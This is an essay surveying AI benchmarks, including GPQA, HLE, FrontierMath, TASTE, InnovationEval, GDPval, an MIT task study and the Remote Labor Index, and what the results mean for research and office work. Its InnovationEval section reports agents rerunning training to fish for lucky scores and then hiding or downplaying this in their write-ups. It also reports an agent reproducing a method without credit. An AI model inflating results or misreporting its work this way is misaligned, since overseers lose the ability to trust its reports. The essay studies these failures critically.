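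Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index on September 4, 2026 because models had saturated it. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy test too, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, rank first and second on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) lists the nine benchmarks in OpenAI's headline charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam is among them, and most of the nine test agents' work in fields such as law, coding and design.

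Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the hardest are in Tier 4. According to the AI software company Vellum, OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. That access might explain some of GPT-6 Astra's lead, but not the 87.8% scored by Claude Fable 5.1, whose maker has no such access.

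### Where "PhD-level" understates the models

A doctoral student in mathematics has to prove something new. In 2026 AI models did this repeatedly, on problems far beyond a normal thesis. Besides the result on how close together primes can be, GPT-6 Astra improved a bound on unusually large gaps between them, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, identifies one as a question about the Hawking-Page transition, a change of state between hot radiation and a black hole. Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every line.

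An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. The proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier described AI as very good at working through a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest" (quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*). That was a fair description of the results at the time, but the Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The term "PhD-level" greatly understates the mathematical ability of a system that helps prove it.

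AI safety research has produced a similar result on a smaller scale. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, described an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

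These agents did research and outperformed professional researchers, but people had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. Likewise, mathematicians had already decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

### What a doctorate certifies

Examiners award a doctorate for original research, which requires several abilities that neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam tests. A student has to choose a question that is worth several years and can be answered in that time, design a study that could prove their hypothesis wrong, and notice when an exciting result is an artefact, caused for example by a faulty sensor or a lucky sample. They also have to keep going, often after the original plan has failed.

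Much of a researcher's work is also less glamorous than the thesis suggests. O*NET's entry for research computer scientists has 15 tasks, and the first is so vague that it could describe almost any work with computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI research, with over sixty tasks in six categories. One part covers watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run healthy again. A reader can use such a list to see which tasks a rising benchmark score covers.

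Choosing a question is the hardest part of research to test, because nobody knows for years whether a research direction was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion as the standard instead, comparing models' preferences with experts' labels on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

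A model that guessed at random on all 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below 50% may be bad luck, and the experts could be wrong about which proposals are better. But the results give no sign that the progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgment.

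GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on TasteVal, a different test with a similar name, where it has the top score. TasteVal is described as a benchmark of "experimental research taste", but Mowshowitz suspects that it measures experimental design more than taste, and that some of the test material may have leaked to the model. If TasteVal does mostly measure design and nothing leaked, models may be getting better at designing studies without getting better at choosing which ones to do.

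### A method that agents failed to rediscover

Epoch AI tested a larger part of the research process in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents must invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a human-written paper the agents had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computation on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but neither had internet access.

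Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. The technique also made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%.

How the agents reported this is more worrying for anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised. When they made no progress, both reran nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better, the kind of result doctoral students learn to distrust. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention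 them at all. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

Newer models didn't match the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble making a known idea work, not just coming up with ideas.

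One paper is a small sample, and SDPO is a demanding standard. Many ideas that human researchers try don't work, whereas SDPO was good enough to publish, so a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. The models are also improving quickly, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes to a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the output. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but couldn't do the open-ended part of the research.

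Anthropic's own assessment fits this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, published a few weeks after the experiment with the 28 researchers, rates the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This isn't conclusive, because although Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its models, it also has a reason to rate them low: finding that they could replace its researchers would raise the risk it has to report under its safety policy. Agents may also contribute substantially without matching researchers. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

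### Do checkable answers explain the split?

Models have done best where a computer can verify the result. A reliable check lets developers reward correct answers during training without paying anyone to grade them, and it lets a trained model make many attempts and keep one that passes.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 contains an example of the second effect. The company entered a version of the model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked near the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The score rose without any improvement in the model's programming ability, because the model had many more chances and the contest's grader picked out the solutions that worked.

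The same arithmetic applies to proofs. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. The proof checker Lean will identify any correct proof. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read 500 plausible proofs to find the roughly five correct ones.

But a checkable answer doesn't guarantee a high score. Every question in Humanity's Last Exam has one, and the scores there are much lower than on FrontierMath. Wrong answer keys account for some of this. Another reason may be that only the examiner has the key. A model can often test a proof or a program while writing it, but may have no way to check an obscure fact about an insect.

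InnovationEval also had a numerical target, and the agents could measure their progress towards it, but each measurement took a lot of computation and contained random error. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. An agent that runs it 20 times and reports the best result will, on average, make it look almost two points better than it is. Something similar may have happened in autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents make small changes to a training program. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that "worked" included new random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a run and can raise the score without any improvement in the method.

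Checkability also can't explain every difference between models. Mathematics and programming both have automatic checks, but models can rank differently on them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index. Presumably the two companies trained their models on different things.

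More accurately, models excel when they can test their own work easily, often and with few errors, on a problem that someone has already chosen. This explains the results on the proofs and the programming contest, and probably those of the Anthropic experiment, where agents could measure each failure. It also fits the poor results on TASTE, although people develop some judgment about research from feedback that is just as slow and unreliable.

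If a computer can check an agent's output, an employer does not need a person to review each result. A mathematics department can therefore give an agent a list of conjectures, leave it to work alone and read only the proofs that Lean accepts, provided that someone has stated each conjecture correctly. A laboratory that lets the same agent choose its next project has no such check. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand to find that the improvements the agents reported were mostly noise or borrowed methods. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch later tried six models, including those two, on its staff's work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

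## Professional tasks graded against experts' work

Most office work has no single correct answer. Two accountants can write different but equally good memos from the same ledgers, and a program can't determine which one the client would prefer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark therefore has professionals compare a model's work with what an experienced person in the same occupation produced for the same request. This makes it much better evidence about paid work than a science exam.

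### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected 44 mostly digital occupations with combined pay of about $3 trillion a year. They took the five with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, except retail, where only four qualified. GPT-4o labeled every task in an occupation's O*NET entry as digital or manual, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

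An occupation's total pay depends on both salaries and the number of people who do the job, so GDPval's list includes order clerks, customer service representatives and concierges as well as lawyers and financial managers. A high average on GDPval is evidence about a broad range of office work, only part of which is "high-income".

The digital labels are also generous. Registered nursing is 81% digital in the detailed scores that Patwardhan and colleagues published, although a benchmark of computer files can cover a nurse's care plans but little bedside work. Counter and rental clerks qualified with 64%, partly because GPT-4o counted answering the telephone as digital, though GDPval contains no telephone calls.

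OpenAI recruited professionals to write the tasks. They had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten, after an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert drew on work from their own career to write a request, usually with reference files attached, and supply a finished deliverable. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times and checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information provided.

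The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and its main results come from this public set. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the average task takes a person seven hours, based on the task writers' own estimates. A few very long tasks raise that average. The public tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and half take five hours or less. Together they involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 more specific tasks, or 14%.

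### From a request to a verdict

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026) reproduces one public task, set at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets future members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. In the role of a concierge, the model has to write the official procedure for booking these stays. The procedure must be a PDF that covers every step and system involved, includes screenshots and the club's branding, and has a layout that works in print and on screen. The model gets two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

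The expert who wrote the task has already made such a PDF, and the model makes its own. Another professional from the same occupation receives the request, the two Word files and both PDFs, without being told which PDF the model made. This grader picks the better PDF or rates them equal, and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the main experiment, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model.

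The request leaves the model little to decide. Someone has already concluded that the concierges need a written procedure, worked out the steps and taken the screenshots. About as much had been decided in advance for the junior analyst's forecast.

The comparison is also not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not change their style, so a grader might recognise some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

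### Scores from September 2025 to April 2026

When OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, with graders judging its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI designed and ran the test, so a competitor's top score makes the results harder to dismiss as advertising. OpenAI's own models had also improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5 in summer 2025.

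By early 2026 the best model's win-or-tie rate had reached roughly 74%, according to the poster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, appears to have the most recent rates: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several generations of models have come out since.

A model that matches the experts would have a win-or-tie rate above the 50% that the poster describes as parity, because the rate counts every tie in the model's favour. If a share *t* of comparisons are ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, the rate is (1 + *t*)/2, so with 20% ties an equally good model would score 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which would indicate equality only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties. It therefore very probably did better than the professionals on these tasks, on average.

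Newer models haven't always done better. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of GDPval that ranks models on the Elo scale. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means graders would prefer Sol's deliverable in about 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models, and may have scored lower because it stopped too early.

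The first results also varied by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. The Decoder suggests that attractive layout, which plain text lacks, swayed the graders. That is plausible, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, so they may have been harder for other reasons. Layout is also a legitimate part of a deliverable such as the concierge's procedure.

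### Why models lost, and how badly

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons by type of error. For each of four leading models, graders mentioned wrong facts in only 2 to 3.5% of all samples. They complained more often that models hadn't followed instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable entirely in about 8% of samples and some required content in another 8%. GPT-5's most common faults were missing content and broken formatting, at about 5% each.

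The low rate of factual errors is reassuring only if graders would have noticed such errors. Graders spent one to two hours on work that took a professional most of a day, and a wrong figure in row 300 of a spreadsheet is much easier to overlook than a missing file.

To find out how serious the failures were, OpenAI asked a second group of experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work. They rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated another 26% or so bad and unfit for use, and roughly half acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. They thought the remaining 23% were better than the professional's work.

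GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and at most about 2% of its deliverables, or one in 55, were catastrophic. At that rate, an agent that did one such task every working day would produce four or five catastrophic deliverables a year. A manager who read everything would probably catch most of them, but an unsupervised agent would send them out. GPT-5's successors lose far less often, and their catastrophic failures have probably become rarer too, but the win-or-tie rate alone can't confirm this because it counts a dull memo and a dangerous one as the same loss. The severity ratings covered only the model's work, so they don't show how often experienced professionals make mistakes this serious.

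Experts often disagree, as the 23% illustrates. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. They measured the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%, compared with 50% for two graders who picked winners by coin toss. Over 1,980 verdicts, the disagreements largely cancel out, so the average score is fairly stable. But in an office, a deliverable usually goes to one manager or client, whose opinion may differ from the next person's.

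OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which is cheaper than human experts and agreed with them 66% of the time. It was less reliable when grading OpenAI's stronger models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and models tend to give their own output higher scores.

Better prompting reduced some of the failures. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares. Researchers wrote a general prompt instructing the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring format errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points without any change to the model, so a GDPval score depends partly on the harness.

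### What happens when the instructions are shorter

The graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. OpenAI tested how much this helped by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or exactly what the result should look like. For the concierge, this might mean a request for a booking procedure without the instruction to take the steps from one file and the screenshots from the other.

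GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, and especially struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI ran this experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates aren't comparable with the headline ones. The experiment also tested only GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

A professional who had never worked at the golf club might also do worse with a vague request, but an employee would know which system the team uses and could ask a colleague about anything else. GDPval gives the model neither advantage. To do the same work from a one-line message, an agent would need access to the firm's records and a way to ask questions, and an employer would have to test it with both.

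Patwardhan and colleagues concede most of this. GDPval's tasks are digital and self-contained, and they leave out work that relies on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task allows one submission, with no feedback or second draft. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. It adds that a job usually involves more than tasks that can be listed.

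Patwardhan and colleagues are more explicit in the 2026 version of the paper, where they warn that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement and say the findings are not meant to justify hiring or firing decisions. Their simplest estimates of the time and money models could save leave out human review. The savings are much smaller in their more careful estimates, which include having an expert check every deliverable and redo the unsatisfactory ones.

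### Mercor's held-out tasks

GDPval's 220 public tasks have been available to AI developers since September 2025. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, has extended GDPval with its own tasks and compared five models on the two sets. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
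| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Claude Fable 5 went from last place to first, and Gemini 3.7 Flash went from third to last. The public scores of the other four models were within 1.5 points of each other, so their order on the public set meant little. Fable 5's rise is harder to explain by chance.

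According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, these percentages are average scores from running 213 of the public tasks four times each, with an AI model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) judging the results. They are not win-or-tie rates, so Opus 5's 85.6% doesn't mean that it matched a professional in 86% of comparisons, and its closeness to GPT-5.5's 84.9% is a coincidence.

Developers may have trained their models on the public tasks. OpenAI withheld the experts' deliverables, so models can't memorise them, but the dataset includes scoring rubrics, which a developer could train a model to satisfy line by line. For example, one public task is to draw an audit sample from a spreadsheet, and the first item in its rubric, as shown in the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope, is two points for submitting an Excel workbook.

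There is evidence that this sort of training works. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether it would do better on GDPval, and it did. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another well-known benchmark, a public test of software engineering, as "increasingly contaminated".

But training on the public set doesn't easily explain the whole table. Of the three Anthropic models among the five, Fable 5 fell by 13.3 points and the two Opus models fell by 22.7 and 25.6. If contamination were the only cause, Anthropic would have had to expose Fable 5 to the public tasks much less than the Opus models. That could have happened, but Fable 5 may also be a more capable model whose style loses marks under the public rubrics.

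Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score and separate models that had clustered near the top of the public set. Greater difficulty explains less well why the model with the lowest public score did best on Mercor's tasks, unless those tasks require different skills.

Grading could also explain the lower scores, since the same quality of work will get a lower mark if the new rubrics list more requirements or the judge applies them more strictly. Mercor's results have changed even on the public tasks. In August 2026, Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* gave 79.9% as the highest score, lower than four of the five public scores in the table. Newer models or a change in the test setup could account for that.

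Testing an older model could help separate these explanations. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, came out before OpenAI released the public tasks, so its training data can't include them. If its score also fell by 20 points on Mercor's set, harder tasks or stricter grading would explain most of the drop. If its score hardly fell, contamination would be the likely cause.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI developers the same kind of material that it uses to test their models, according to Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking*, an investor research page. A finding that public benchmarks overstate models' abilities makes private, expert-written tasks more valuable. This gives Mercor a reason to publicise a large drop, though it doesn't obviously favour Fable 5 over the other models. A developer that had bought training tasks from Mercor might also do better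 on Mercor's tests. In one experiment, Mercor (2026) supplied 874 tasks for training a model and then measured the gains on its own benchmark of office work, which contained none of those tasks.

An employer's own files are not in any public dataset either, so Mercor's lower scores are the better guide to how a model would do on unfamiliar work, unless Mercor deliberately picked difficult tasks. Even the leading model earned only 65% of the available marks, and a single important omission can lead a client to send a document back.

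### Thousands of tasks, judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study from MIT's FutureTech group, covers a broader range of tasks than GDPval, which examines 44 occupations in some depth. The researchers started with 18,786 tasks in O*NET and had GPT-4 select those in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words for each selected task, and 11,536 tasks passed the checks. The researchers collected text-only answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

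The judges were American workers, recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then rated five answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits and it would be minimally sufficient. An 8 means average quality and a 9 superior quality, also without edits. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success, because the answer needed "no human intervention". Of the 17,205 ratings so far, covering more than 3,000 tasks, 60% were successes. That figure includes answers from small and old models.

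"No human intervention" is a slightly misleading name for this standard. The successful answers needed no editing, but a worker with relevant experience had read each one and judged it good enough. An employer who skipped that review would also use the 40% of answers that were not good enough.

The most surprising finding is that success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve in which the log-odds of success are 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(*T*), where *T* is the time in minutes that a person would need. If the success rate is 60% at one task length, it is only about 8 points lower for tasks ten times as long. The table shows the success rates given by this curve and by the matching curves for stricter standards.

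| Human time needed | At least sufficient | At least average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 45% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Requiring work of average quality instead of sufficient quality lowers the success rate by about 11 percentage points, roughly as much as lengthening the task from one hour to 40.

By contrast, the same kind of curve was more than three times as steep when Mertens and colleagues fitted it to METR's research and software tasks. GDPval's win rates were also highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

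The format of the MIT study may explain part of the difference. One five-minute task is to write out three restaurant bills after the payment system fails, and one week-long task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A model can outline that programme in 700 words, and a reader may well find the outline usable. But a person who spent a week on it would presumably talk to the managers, check the budget and write much more. Most judges also saw the model's answers before they estimated how long the task takes. So the study shows that models can write acceptable short answers to big assignments, but it is weaker evidence that they can carry out a week of work.

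Success rates also varied by field, and were lower in some of the best-paid fields than in some lower-paid ones. Models succeeded on 47% of legal answers, 52% in the sciences and 53% in management, compared with 66% in food preparation and 71% in construction. The legal figure rests on only 250 ratings, and the written part of a construction job may be fairly simple. Still, a claim about "high-income knowledge workers" should rest on results from those workers' fields, since an average over all occupations would overstate how well models do in them.

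### Comparing the two studies

Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat GDPval's experts 47.6% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. In their MIT study, Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models in the same quarter succeeded on about 65% of tasks that take three to four hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the MIT study only required answers to be usable, while GDPval required work as good as an experienced professional's.

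GPT-5's GDPval results can be roughly converted to the MIT standard. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, and the second group of experts found about 29% of those losing deliverables unfit for use, then at least 82% of all its deliverables were usable. By this estimate, GDPval gives a more favourable picture than the MIT study. One reason may be that GPT-5 could search the web and run code in GDPval, whereas models in the MIT study could only write text. Another may be that the MIT group of leading models included some smaller ones.

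The MIT judges rated no human answers, so neither study shows whether a 65% success rate is close to what a typical employee would achieve by the same standard or far below it. GDPval's main advantage is that it has a human comparison for every task. The MIT study covers many more occupations and includes ordinary workers' opinions of what is good enough, which may be closer to the standard a busy office applies.

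Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80 to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, and near-perfect results several years later. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. However, the forecast may be too low. The best GDPval score rose by 37 points in the seven months after September 2025, while the MIT curves imply gains of 8 to 11 points a year. Training aimed at GDPval could explain part of that gap. A win-or-tie rate can also rise quickly once models are about as good as the experts, because small improvements then change the outcome of many comparisons.

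The researchers, funded by Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company, also caution against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that firms could automate today. Their scenarios contain all the information the model needs, but in a firm, someone may have to collect that information from several systems, and privacy rules may forbid giving it to a model.

The judges in both studies also didn't pay for the work or have to rely on it afterwards, unlike the clients behind the Remote Labor Index, who had already paid freelancers to do their projects.

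## Freelance projects that clients had already paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed, usually for paying clients. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, released the benchmark in October 2025. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, price and deliverable.

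The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A month earlier, the best model on GDPval had matched or beaten professionals in almost half of comparisons.

### The projects and the judges

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual projects. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and paid them an average of $41 per sample. After several rounds of checks, 240 projects remained. Clients had paid for most of these. The rest include work that the researchers found online or commissioned, so some of the prices are professionals' own estimates.

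The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, including animation, architecture, music production and data analysis. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large ones raise both averages. Half took 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less. The researchers published ten projects as examples and keep the other 230 private, so developers can't easily train models on those.

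Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team, conversations with the client or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing and related fields, because AI could already do many of those projects and testing them would have taught little.

The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. In the first tests, its instructions included "Do not ask any questions." Three judges compare the result with the freelancer's version. A deliverable passes if most of them think it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's work is allowed small flaws if the freelancer's has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

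Judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every deliverable that passed, and in another 50 comparisons that they judged themselves, they found no good work that the judges had rejected. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with judges wrongly rejecting up to 5.8% of deliverables, more than twice the best agent's score. The first results therefore show that agents nearly always failed, but they don't establish whether the true success rate was nearer 2% or 7%.

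### An apartment, and other failures

One of the published projects is to redesign an apartment. The client supplies a scan of the official floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants three designs for the bathroom and six ways to arrange the furniture. Each bathroom design must include a 3D model and at least three renders, which are realistic images of the finished room made from the model. The client also wants drawings of the lights, sockets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

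The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes GPT-5.5's attempt at this project. The bathroom render looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client might like the picture and only later discover that the model was unusable.

Most failures in the first tests were cruder. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations of six agents.

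| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files or unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a deliverable can have several faults. A freelancer would notice most of these faults on opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking required looking around a building or playing a game. The fake render is more dangerous to a client than an empty file, because the client might not notice the problem before sending the render to a builder.

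Agents did best where the work consisted mainly of sound, images, text or code. Their acceptable work included two Halloween advertisements, an interactive map of the World Happiness Report and sound effects for a retro video game. The projects they succeeded on tended to be cheaper. Manus, the commercial agent that led when the benchmark launched, succeeded on six projects worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average price.

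### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In the next table, the scores up to July 2026 come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The November scores come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which draws them from the comparisons Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
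|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The leaderboard's 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the researchers probably added the missing projects after the restrictions ended.

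With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Manus and Opus 4.6 differed by only four projects, which could easily be chance, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 differed by about 60. Anthropic had a product to promote when it published the highest score, but Scale Labs runs the benchmark's human evaluations, so Anthropic probably didn't grade its own model.

The automation rate can rise so quickly partly because a single bad part can ruin a project. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole project about 3% of the time (0.7^10). At 90% per part, it does so about 35% of the time. Errors in real projects aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent can have a low automation rate even when much of its work is nearly finished, and how moderate improvements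 can suddenly make that work acceptable.

### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two benchmarks for Epoch AI. The top scores belonged to different models, but GPT-5.2 alone showed a similar gap, scoring 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the RLI at a medium one.

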